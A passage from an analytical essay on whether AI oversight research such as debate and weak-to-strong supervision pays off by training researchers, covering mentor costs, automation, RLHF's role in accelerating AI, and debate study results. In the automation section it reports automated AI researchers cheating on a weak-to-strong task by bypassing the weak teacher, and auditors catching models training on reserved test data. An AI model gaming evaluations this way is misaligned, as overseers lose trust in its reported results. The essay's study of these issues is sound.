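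Florio and colleagues' cost-benefit study of the Large Hadron Collider is a strong precedent for the talent argument. *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015), a commentary on an early version of the study, notes that evaluators sometimes treat education purely as a cost. Florio and colleagues found that education could be what makes an expensive project worthwhile. They expected the collider's benefits to exceed its costs by €2.9 billion. Without the training benefits, it would have lost €2.6 billion.

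However, the 9.3% relies on the trainees' own guesses at what they would have earned otherwise. Florio and colleagues write that they would ideally have compared former trainees with similar people who had never worked at the collider, but most trainees had arrived too recently. People good enough to get into CERN would probably have earned above-average salaries anyway. Current students expected almost the same premium that former students reported, which Florio and colleagues took as a sign that information about salaries was widespread. But a whole group can share a mistaken belief, as the programmers in METR's trial did when they thought AI had saved them time and it had slowed them down. If the real effect on pay was less than about half of what the trainees reported, the collider's expected costs exceeded its benefits.

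Salary is also a poor measure of what a safety funder wants. A physicist's salary at a bank counts toward the collider's benefits, but a safety project loses out when a researcher it trained leaves for a bank. Measuring the value of researchers' work for safety instead would fix this, but it would require the same guesses about relevance that make the CAIS figures so uncertain.

### What only an oversight project teaches

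Many of the collider's trainees would presumably have learned a great deal on another large experiment. The same objection applies to oversight research, because any empirical project with good mentors teaches people to design an experiment, write code, notice a suspicious result and finish a paper. If the same 20 people, mentors and money would have added four researcher-years through a project on evaluations, choosing oversight accounts for only 0.5 of the 4.5 researcher-years.

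The people who ran these debate projects could probably have mentored on other subjects, since Irving has also worked on safety cases and Barnes moved to evaluations. A defender could reply that some mentors would have given a year only to debate, so the realistic alternative was no training at all. That may be true of a few enthusiasts.

Running experiments on people looks like the best candidate for a skill that only oversight projects teach. Interpretability researchers mostly form hypotheses about how a model works internally and test them by changing parts of it. Their assistants can learn a lot of engineering this way, but they seldom have to recruit participants or work out what the participants misunderstood.

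Evaluation projects, however, often involve people. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) needed reliable human judgements for *TASTE*, which tests how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. For each research question, four researchers scored several proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so that agreement reached by persuasion within a pair did not count. Discussing the proposals and keeping only the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Some of the disagreements came from people misreading a proposal.

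This work is much like running a debate study, and Baig did it as an Anthropic fellow. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also required managing human participants. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to design machine-learning experiments and compared them with AI models doing the same. They paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject beforehand and forbade them to use AI when planning experiments or interpreting results. A separate AI agent wrote the code for both groups without being told whether it was working for a person or a model.

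Jaffe and Sherburn also had to guard against cheating. Before using a task, they tried to break it by hand and with AI. After each run, an AI auditor looked for scores obtained in ways the task did not permit, and the researchers checked everything it flagged. The most common violation was training on data that every task reserved for checking results. Assistants on a project like this would learn to distrust a good score, just as Barnes's group learned to distrust a debater who kept winning.

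Only oversight projects teach protocol thinking, the skill of designing rules under which a liar should lose. Evaluators usually need it less because they choose tasks with measurable results, and interpretability researchers rarely need a judge. But the skill has been most useful in further oversight work, such as the safety case based on debate. Barnes and Rein went on to jobs that mostly require skills an evaluation project could also have taught them. Protocol thinking is therefore worth little to a critic who expects oversight research to lead nowhere.

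Debate projects can also, unusually, use people with no background in machine learning. A student debater could take part in the New York experiments without writing any code, whereas an interpretability project would probably have had no role for her. If some of those students later entered safety work, debate projects reached people whom other projects would have missed, but it isn't known what most of them went on to do.

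### Scarce mentors and early projects

A project in 2026 has to compete for mentors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that the field is good at producing young researchers but short of experienced people to guide them. Research managers are especially hard to find, although a good one does not have to be an outstanding researcher. According to the essay, new training programmes would still be valuable if they aimed at more senior people or at jobs that are still hard to fill.

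The employers MATS interviewed described the same shortage, even where they had money to hire more juniors. If mentors are scarcer than money, the return per dollar is misleading, and a funder should also count the mentors' time.

In the invented example, suppose four senior researchers each spend a quarter of a year supervising the 20 trainees. If a year of a senior researcher's time is worth three years of a junior's, the project uses up the equivalent of three researcher-years to add 4.5, for a net gain of 1.5. If a senior year is worth ten junior years, the ratio CAIS used for scientists and PhD students, there is a net loss of 5.5. This slightly overstates what the project uses up, because trainees also do research for their mentors. But counting that research makes the talent argument depend on the research's value, which it was supposed to avoid.

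The interviews also suggest an advantage for longer projects. Employers told MATS that they rely mainly on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from someone whose judgement they trust. Some complained that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. The New York debates lasted much longer, so Bowman and Michael could have given an employer a much better reference. A year-long evaluation project would have the same advantage.

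The first oversight projects may well have had a higher return than anything a funder could start now, because the field was so much smaller. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project in 2019 trained five people, and that 60% of them went into safety work when only 30% would have done so without it. Equally good candidates would otherwise have filled only one in five of their jobs, and the training has been useful for the seven years since. The project added 5 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 7 = 8.4 researcher-years. That is almost twice the total in the later example, which trained four times as many people.

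CAIS's preference for early research would increase the difference. It argued that young fields tend to grow exponentially, so an area of research that had started a year earlier might now have 20% more researchers. At that rate, a year of work in 2019 would be worth almost five times as much as a year of work in 2026. People who started in 2019 have also had time to become senior researchers, whom the field now lacks.

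There are good reasons to doubt that the advantage is so large. When the field was smaller, it also had fewer openings for trainees. CAIS acknowledged that some people think the most valuable safety research has to wait for more advanced models, in which case a year of early work could be worth less than a year of later work. Even if the early return was high, it is a poor guide to whether to fund another debate project in 2026, when newcomers have many more ways into the field.

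### How long the training stays useful

The example assumed that training stays useful for three years. That may be too long for someone who learns to run experiments in 2026, because AI systems are learning to run them too.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one demonstration from oversight research itself, a weak-to-strong experiment in which two human researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work. Their best result recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour for each copy.

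The best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a larger model with its production training system. Some of the AI researchers also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to always choose that answer.

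Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set up a similar contest on problems such as deception and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs. They asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose training methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven problems that the human ideas covered, the automated researchers' best method did better than the best human one. The automated researchers took about six hours on average to get ahead. (Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on weak-to-strong supervision at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic. This adds a sixth confirmed move to the five counted earlier, though he too was already at a frontier company.)

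The comparison favours the AI researchers because the people could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also compared each human idea with the best of about 150 AI attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. But they paid the people $150 an hour, and an AI researcher cost about $4. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from did not improve their results. On problems with a clear score, two and a half years of experience may therefore be worth much less than it used to be.

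Chen and colleagues chose those problems because public tests could measure success, and they named scalable oversight as an example of alignment work that is harder to judge. But the weak-to-strong experiment shows that some oversight research also has a clear measure of success. Someone who mainly learned to tune methods against such a measure is probably more exposed to automation than someone who learned to work out what judges in a debate had misunderstood.

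AI models are weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. When Baig and colleagues asked them to choose the better of two safety proposals, the best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. The team estimated that another researcher would have agreed on 77%. Chance would give 50%, and the margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so even the best model may be little better than chance.

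Two studies from November 2026 found a similar weakness in other fields. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that scientists later published. The AI models chose many of the same tasks and methods as the scientists but rarely arrived at the scientists' concrete plans, and expert reviewers thought the AI proposals less likely to succeed. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested AI models against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

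That is mixed news for anyone who learned to design studies on an oversight project. In the TasteVal tests, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same results as the best human experts with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, easily checked feedback, which a study of human judges does not provide. But Hall and Myers's result suggests that AI models can also design good studies of people.

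Training could realistically stay useful for one year instead of three, in which case the project in the example would add 1.5 researcher-years instead of 4.5. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend will continue and that their tasks resemble real research at AI companies.

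A trained person might also become more valuable by directing AI systems that do research. If they triple her output for a year, she does as much in that year as she would have in three years without them. MATS's interviewees thought experienced people would gain most. They said senior engineers can spot and correct bad code written by AI, while juniors often accept it. They expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose a promising question and judge the results.

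Some oversight projects teach that kind of judgement. Barnes had to keep working out why a set of debate rules had failed and what to try next. An assistant who mainly scheduled debaters and recorded their scores got much less practice at it, even if she spent as long on the project.

The prospect of automation also makes it more valuable to train people who can start work soon. In CAIS's estimates, the university group, which included PhD students, ranked first among the student programmes when research lost its value quickly and joint last when it did not. A two-year oversight project for undergraduates would therefore be risky in 2026, because some of the skills it taught might be obsolete before anyone used them. A ten-week fellowship would avoid the two-year delay, but it may be too short to teach the judgement that employers expect to need.

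## Can training researchers do harm or go to waste?

In the estimates so far, a trainee who leaves safety work has no effect on a project's value. Her training should count against the project if she goes on to make AI more capable, because that leaves everyone else less time to make it safe. A trainee can also join a safety team and achieve little because the team lacks computing power or its company disbands it.

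### From debate to ChatGPT

Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that safety researchers, including the inventors of oversight methods, did a great deal to speed up AI. He traces a path from those inventors' proposals to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, and then to ChatGPT.

The early links are well documented, largely by Christiano, who was involved. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalls starting work on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017, when Dario Amodei was his manager. Irving joined that year and in 2018 set up a larger team to apply RLHF to language models. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the effort to put it into products, which resulted in InstructGPT.

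RLHF also needed language models good enough to be worth training this way. Ngo quotes Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Amodei says he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". According to Ngo, this was part of Amodei's case for building GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ngo's understanding is that Irving supported the strategy inside OpenAI and Christiano opposed it.

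The evidence for the later links is weaker. By 2021, when Ngo joined OpenAI, John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting this as safety research, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team at the time remembers hearing the same argument and telling everyone involved that it was a bad one. Ngo names Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders among the safety-minded researchers who worked on WebGPT anyway. He bases the last step on his "understanding" that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and on an unnamed team member who described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

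Two of those names also appear on oversight projects. Wu later co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, and an engineer named William Saunders worked on Ought's film-review experiment. If he is the same person, he went from an oversight project to a frontier company and helped build a forerunner of ChatGPT. He would probably count as a success in a placement rate, because he went there to work on safety.

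Irving's move to DeepMind had a similar effect. Ngo, who worked there from 2018 to 2020, writes that its senior researchers expected progress to come from agents in virtual worlds and paid little attention to GPT-2. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Irving arrived knowing that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times larger, but he could not say so. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. What Irving knew helped a second company join the race to build language models, although the talent argument counts it as a benefit when researchers carry knowledge between organisations.

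Ngo says he cannot reliably work out whether faster progress has been bad for the world. His account is good evidence that oversight researchers helped make AI more capable, but to count that as a harm, one also has to know how much time it took from safety work and what safety gained in return.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano still stands behind his work on RLHF. Debate and recursive reward modelling both train a model on the judgements of a slow, expensive overseer. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical, so he set out to build RLHF, the simple version, before attempting the harder ones.

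Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended that order in his reply to Ngo. He argued that if researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they would not have known whether the improvement came from the debating or just from the human ratings.

Ngo replies that the harder methods never really followed. He knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, and says neither went very far. This undervalues the physics debates a little, since they at least uncovered the problem of obfuscated arguments, but it still weakens the case for RLHF as a stepping stone.

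Christiano also argues that RLHF did little to speed up AI. He thinks imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, would have worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was profitable. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He estimates that he sped it up by a few tenths of a percent over that period, or a few days.

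Even a few days could be expensive. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety and that dangerous AI arrives three days sooner. The field then loses:

1,000 × 3 ÷ 365 = 8.2 researcher-years

That is almost exactly what the hypothetical 2019 project gained by training five people. The comparison is rough, because RLHF also made models safer in some ways and Christiano was not a trainee. But it shows how easily a small acceleration can cancel the benefit of a small training project.

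Christiano would object that a day saved early is not worth a full day later. If safety researchers hold a technique back, he argues, they create an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that companies then make quickly. Progress would be slower at first but faster near the end. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen then, because researchers will have more dangerous models to study. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this argument to defend speeding up almost every input to AI, each time assuming that some other input would limit the speed of progress.

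In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, someone asked Christiano in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, to imagine that his research had turned out badly for the world and to explain why. He gave five possibilities in rough order of likelihood. The first was that he had crowded out people who would have done better work on alignment, and the last was that he had hastened dangerous AI. Anyone who trains researchers in a favoured method also risks crowding out better work.

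### How much RLHF did for ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, strongly disagreed with Christiano about ChatGPT. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of that effect.

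Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy for them to try. The underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and most people had not noticed. He expected that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

The nearest thing to a test is a comparison of two OpenAI models from the same year. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to copy the outputs that people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF in a narrower sense, using a learned model of people's ratings as the reward. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Another commenter, who had tried conversing with the older model, thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. But OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data. The older model depended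 on human ratings too, so the comparison cannot show what ChatGPT would have been like without any human feedback.

Ngo relies on a different comparison, in which OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that the larger model had already been trained on human examples, which would make this strong evidence against Christiano. However, the InstructGPT paper treats plain GPT-3 and the version trained on examples as separate baselines, and this result is for plain GPT-3. It therefore shows the effect of the whole training process, including the training on examples, rather than of RLHF alone. Barnes also suggested that InstructGPT was fitted too closely to its raters' tastes, and Ngo agreed that allowing for this might shrink its advantage considerably.

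Habryka and Ngo both cite Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot notorious in early 2023 for its unhinged replies, as an example of a chatbot without RLHF. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training instead, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not.

The two men were closer on the size of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano estimated that its release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. If RLHF accounts for half of the effect, it brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks on Habryka's estimate and by at most two on Christiano's. For a field of 1,000 people, a two-week acceleration takes away about 38 researcher-years. A four-week acceleration takes away about 77, far more than any of the training examples so far has produced.

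These losses count against the researchers only if RLHF would have arrived later without them. Christiano thought someone else would soon have used it, and named Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, as a likely candidate. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and would probably have held off if Christiano had argued forcefully against it. He added that the only other leading lab with a comparable system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

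This is the replacement objection again, applied to harm instead of benefit. If we excuse the researchers because others would have done the same work just as soon, we must also give them equally little credit for what RLHF did for safety.

Marks thinks safety gained a lot, because today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and because they write out their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can still follow much of it. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but thinks this was mostly luck. When a commenter told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had liked one of the early RLHF papers, Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

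### How many trainees go into capabilities research

Christiano and Irving were unusually influential, so their careers are weak evidence about the average trainee. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) described the worry that training programmes encourage people who end up advancing AI as real and important. The few available counts suggest that most trainees don't take openly capabilities-focused jobs.

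| Group | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine fellowships (Clay) | Jobs at frontier labs outside safety teams | About 30 of 647 (4.5%) |
| MATS, first four programmes | Capabilities work, as published | 1 of 72 (1.4%) |
| The same, with two late replies | Capabilities work | 3 of 74 (4%) |
| MATS, later career data | Safety jobs for each capabilities job | 8 to 1 |

Clay's 4.5% is another rough estimate from his review of public profiles. It might include people who work on policy or security at a frontier lab, and it would exclude capabilities researchers at smaller companies, so it is not really a count of capabilities researchers.

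The MATS figures depend heavily on a few people's answers. A correction to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who said they worked on capabilities, two of whom had replied too late to be counted in the published percentages. One entry was Anthropic's pretraining team, which is plainly capabilities work. Another was "AI safety-boosting startups" at a business incubator, which many people would call safety work.

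The 8-to-1 ratio comes from a reply by someone at MATS to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. It is much less favourable than the earlier survey, in which 35 people had alignment jobs or internships and one worked on capabilities. People may have moved into capabilities research over time, or those who had already done so may have ignored the survey. The reply does not define either kind of job, so it is hard to tell why the ratios differ. A later MATS survey doesn't help, because its categories overlap. Of 18 people from one cohort, it places 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs.

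If Ngo is right, all these counts leave out the greatest danger, because Christiano, Irving and Hilton would each have appeared in them as a safety researcher.

### Would an even split still help?

Some people argue that a programme can send half its graduates into capabilities research and still do good, because safety is the smaller field. A commenter on the capacity-building essay, citing Kidd, gave the example of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 people to each side, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1.

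The ratio is the right thing to look at under some simple assumptions. Suppose dangerous AI arrives after W years of capabilities work. With C capabilities researchers, that takes W ÷ C years. In that time, S safety researchers do:

safety work = W × S ÷ C

Before the programme, the total is 0.1 × W. Afterwards it is (1,500 ÷ 10,500) × W, or about 0.143 × W, 43% more, even though dangerous AI arrives about 5% sooner. On these assumptions, a programme breaks even when it produces one safety researcher for every ten capabilities researchers. The person at MATS who gave the 8-to-1 ratio thought the break-even point was probably nearer one in 100. MATS's reported record is far better than either break-even point.

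The calculation's weak point is its assumption that every recruit counts equally. If the 500 who go into capabilities research are each ten times as productive as the average person there, they add the equivalent of 5,000 people. The ratio is then 1,500 ÷ 15,000, or 0.1, and the benefit disappears. Ngo believes the real multiple is larger, and that people who take advanced AI seriously enough to worry about it have achieved "orders of magnitude more capabilities progress" than equally clever researchers who don't.

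That is surely untrue of the typical fellow, but it may be true of a few founders and research leaders, whose effects could outweigh everyone else's. Another commenter on the capacity-building essay suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to bring people into AI safety, in which case those efforts have probably done more harm than good so far. Habryka replied that anyone who counts those costs so broadly must count the benefits just as broadly, including the community of people who have now thought about the problem for years.

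The simple formula also assumes that more people can make up for less time, but some research has to happen in sequence, and governments may need years to pass a law however many people advise them. On the other hand, frontier companies have plenty of applicants. If a company would otherwise have hired someone equally good, a graduate who moves into capabilities research doesn't increase the number of people doing it.

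### When a safety hire achieves little

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team produced the weak-to-strong paper that December. By May 2024 both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team, ten months after setting it up.

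When Leike left, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never supplied the promised 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

Not all the members stayed in safety research. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner went to Anthropic. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligent AI safely, work that could count as either safety or capabilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, Situational Awareness, which Ngo says recently invested $400 million in easing a bottleneck in chip production. All four co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper.

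This was a poor return on OpenAI's investment in a team, but it counts less against the talent argument. Anthropic has since run its own weak-to-strong experiments, so the line of work continued after the team that started it was gone. The researchers lost time, first while they waited for computing power and then while they changed jobs. If a trainee can do useful work for only 60% of the years she spends in safety jobs, the 4.5 researcher-years in the earlier example fall to 2.7.

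The Superalignment team's short life was not unusual for OpenAI. By early 2021, the company's main alignment team had already been led by Irving, then Christiano, then Leike. Christiano said he would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure had not put him in charge, and that he had less reason to stay once many of the people he talked to had gone. Ngo said he left mainly because OpenAI dissolved the team he worked on.

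A team can also last for years without much influence. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, replying to Ngo, recalled that the company used to steer researchers towards dismissing questions about existential risk as science fiction. The safety team could publish more freely only after months of internal lobbying. Marks has found Anthropic's leaders generally responsive to good arguments, but he doesn't recommend joining a company just to gain influence over it. He expects employees to lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. Companies can assign much of the alignment work that improves their products to people with no particular interest in safety, so a trained safety researcher may add little there.

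Marks thinks METR, Redwood Research and government institutes are among the better places for someone who wants to improve the world. But working outside the AI companies also has drawbacks. One researcher said his group in Prague, Alignment of Complex Systems, noticed in early 2023 that language models would work better with space to think before they answered. The group kept quiet about this to avoid speeding up AI. He said it got almost no credit for this, and that it had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026.

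## Is the talent argument a rationalization?

Someone who spent years on debate has a reason to want the talent argument to be true. If no company ever uses the method, the people who trained by working on it may be the best remaining result. The argument would then be a rationalization, a reason people find afterwards for a conclusion they already wanted.

Three signs would suggest that the talent argument is a rationalization: people began making it only after the research disappointed them, it would excuse any other project equally well, and its supporters would accept no finding as evidence against it. Calling it a rationalization also assumes that the research failed, which is less certain than it may seem.

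### What people promised in advance

Funders and researchers often write down what they hope a project will achieve, so readers can check whether training was among their aims from the start. Open Philanthropy explained its $525,000 grant to Ought in *Ought — General Support (2018)*. It considered research on deliberation and amplification important and neglected, trusted Christiano's enthusiasm for the plan, and thought Stuhlmüller would notice problems and adjust. Ought planned to use the money to hire up to four people, probably including a web developer, an operations manager and one more researcher. Open Philanthropy wanted them for the work they would do at Ought and did not mention what they might learn or where they might go next.

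Open Philanthropy planned to ask Ought every year about its hiring, research, software and testing, and whether other researchers were building on its work. To renew the grant, it wanted to see impressive research progress, and it called other measures of success "less important at this time". It gave another $1 million in 2019 and about $1.6 million in 2020, for much the same reasons, according to its *Ought — General Support (2020)*. In all, Ought received about $3.1 million from a funder that was paying for research.

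Recruitment was an early goal at OpenAI. In February 2019, before the physics debates began, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They proposed replacing the AI debaters with people, which would turn debate into a social science experiment that required no machine learning. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) announced that the company was hiring social scientists to do this full-time. It wanted people who already knew how to design rigorous experiments, because it thought a background in machine learning was not enough.

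Irving and Askell wrote about training judges rather than researchers. Earlier research had found that some amateurs forecast world events unusually well and improved further with practice. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They thought the work might eventually need thousands or tens of thousands of people to answer questions and judge debates, and many social scientists to get the best information from them.

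They also explained that if debate failed, the negative result would give researchers more time to switch to another method, and what they had learned about human judgement would partly carry over to it. Irving gave a similar answer more than six years later, in a talk written up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He said that if none of the projects he was helping to fund worked, evidence that the problem is hard would still be useful to policymakers. He did not list trained researchers among the remaining benefits either time.

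Bringing in new researchers became an explicit aim in 2023, when OpenAI and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants for work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong supervision, interpretability and other subjects. OpenAI wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants* that it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field". Applicants needed no experience in alignment. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. OpenAI said it hoped to continue the fellowship "if this goes well", but did not define what that meant.

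Anthropic went further with its 2024 fellowship, arguing that safety research needed a broader pool of people and that about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year had shown the value of supporting newcomers. However, it aimed for each fellow to produce a paper and set no target for how many should later work in safety.

The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in 2025, is also mostly about research. UK AISI noted that many of its alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those subjects. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI welcomed people who had never considered alignment before. But it judged proposals on whether they were relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and on whether the team could deliver, and it gave no credit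 for training anyone.

| Source | Main aim | Plan for people | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2018 | Research at Ought | Hire up to four staff | Research progress |
| *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, 2019 | Test human judges | Recruit experienced social scientists | Whether honest debaters win |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Research on controlling superhuman AI | Bring in newcomers | None announced |
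| Anthropic, 2024 | Faster research and more researchers | Fund and mentor newcomers | A paper from each fellow |
| UK AISI, 2025 | Research on alignment and control | Attract other disciplines | Outcomes agreed with each project |

The suspicion about timing is therefore fair for the older projects. Barnes is the best example of someone oversight research may have trained, and she ran her debates when OpenAI's stated aim was to test human judges. Anyone who now cites METR as a benefit of those debates is giving a reason that the organisers did not give in advance. The organisers may still have had it in mind, since grant write-ups and research proposals leave out many things people hope for.

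The suspicion is much weaker for later work. Two of the 2024 debate paper's authors worked on it through MATS, which exists to bring people into safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic also announced their hopes for newcomers before choosing any. They had the same hopes for interpretability and several other subjects, so they were probably not making excuses for debate in particular.

### Did the research fail?

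The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read long stories, mostly science fiction. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each citing up to three short excerpts as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers.

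Some of the workers saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they had mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need more than one turn, since neither writer could respond to the other.

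*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested this. Ten professional writers added counter-arguments, and the 16 best judges from a pilot had five minutes for each decision. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments, 72.8% after reading the first arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The drop was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a benefit.

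Bowman co-wrote both papers, and his group's next attempt was the New York project with student debaters. This time the judges could not open the story at all, and the debaters could answer each other over several rounds. Debate now did better, but the researchers had also changed what they compared it with.

| Study | Alternative to debate | Correct with the alternative | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
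| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story and excerpts, no arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | One adviser, wrong half the time | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | One adviser, wrong half the time | 78% | 88% |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), harder questions | One adviser, wrong half the time | 56.7% | 65.7% |

The last three results show that two opposed advisers are better than one who may be lying. They don't contradict the 2022 finding that arguments add little for someone who can already see the relevant parts of the story, because debaters who quote from a hidden story give the judge evidence as well as arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, similarly points out that debate's advantage in this line of research shrinks when the judge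 can see the text, so some of that advantage probably comes from finding evidence.

The 2024 study in the last row, led by Samuel Arnesen, used AI models as the debaters and the judge. It also separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of the exchange between them. When two advisers argued for opposite answers without responding to each other, the judge was right on 62.0% of the harder questions, so more than half of debate's nine-point advantage over a single adviser came from hearing both sides. On the easier questions, nearly all of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides, since the judge was right on 82.5% with debate and 82.2% with the two separate advisers.

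Debate has done less well on other kinds of question. Michael said in a 2024 talk that DeepMind had tested it with weaker AI models as judges and had not found a benefit where there was no hidden text to quote. The tests included GPQA, which Michael's own group had built partly to test debate, and he called the result a little disappointing. The DeepMind researchers remained optimistic. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), they pointed out that they had tested debate only as a way of reaching answers and had no direct evidence about training, its main purpose.

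More recent work gives a better idea of when debate helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gave five pairs of stronger and weaker models programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the pairs, compared with hearing only the proposer, and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected right answers hardly more often.

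The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its criticism. In the two failed pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism without checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a company could get most of the benefit from a single critique for less money. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and again nobody trained a model on the judge's verdicts.

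Human judges may be better than AI judges at using a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured judges' beliefs before and after the debate, which matters because a judge who already knows the answer makes debate look more useful than it is. The human judges moved toward the correct answer and the weaker models did not. Judges who started out unsure gained the most. The study partly fills a gap in the New York experiments, where the judges began with no strong opinion and so had little to unlearn.

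If people are much better judges than AI models, debate will be expensive to use. Michael expected it to need about as much human feedback and computing power as companies already use for RLHF before it could compete. He thought organisations with a lot of both were best placed to try. Researchers are also still looking for the method's weaknesses, for example in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

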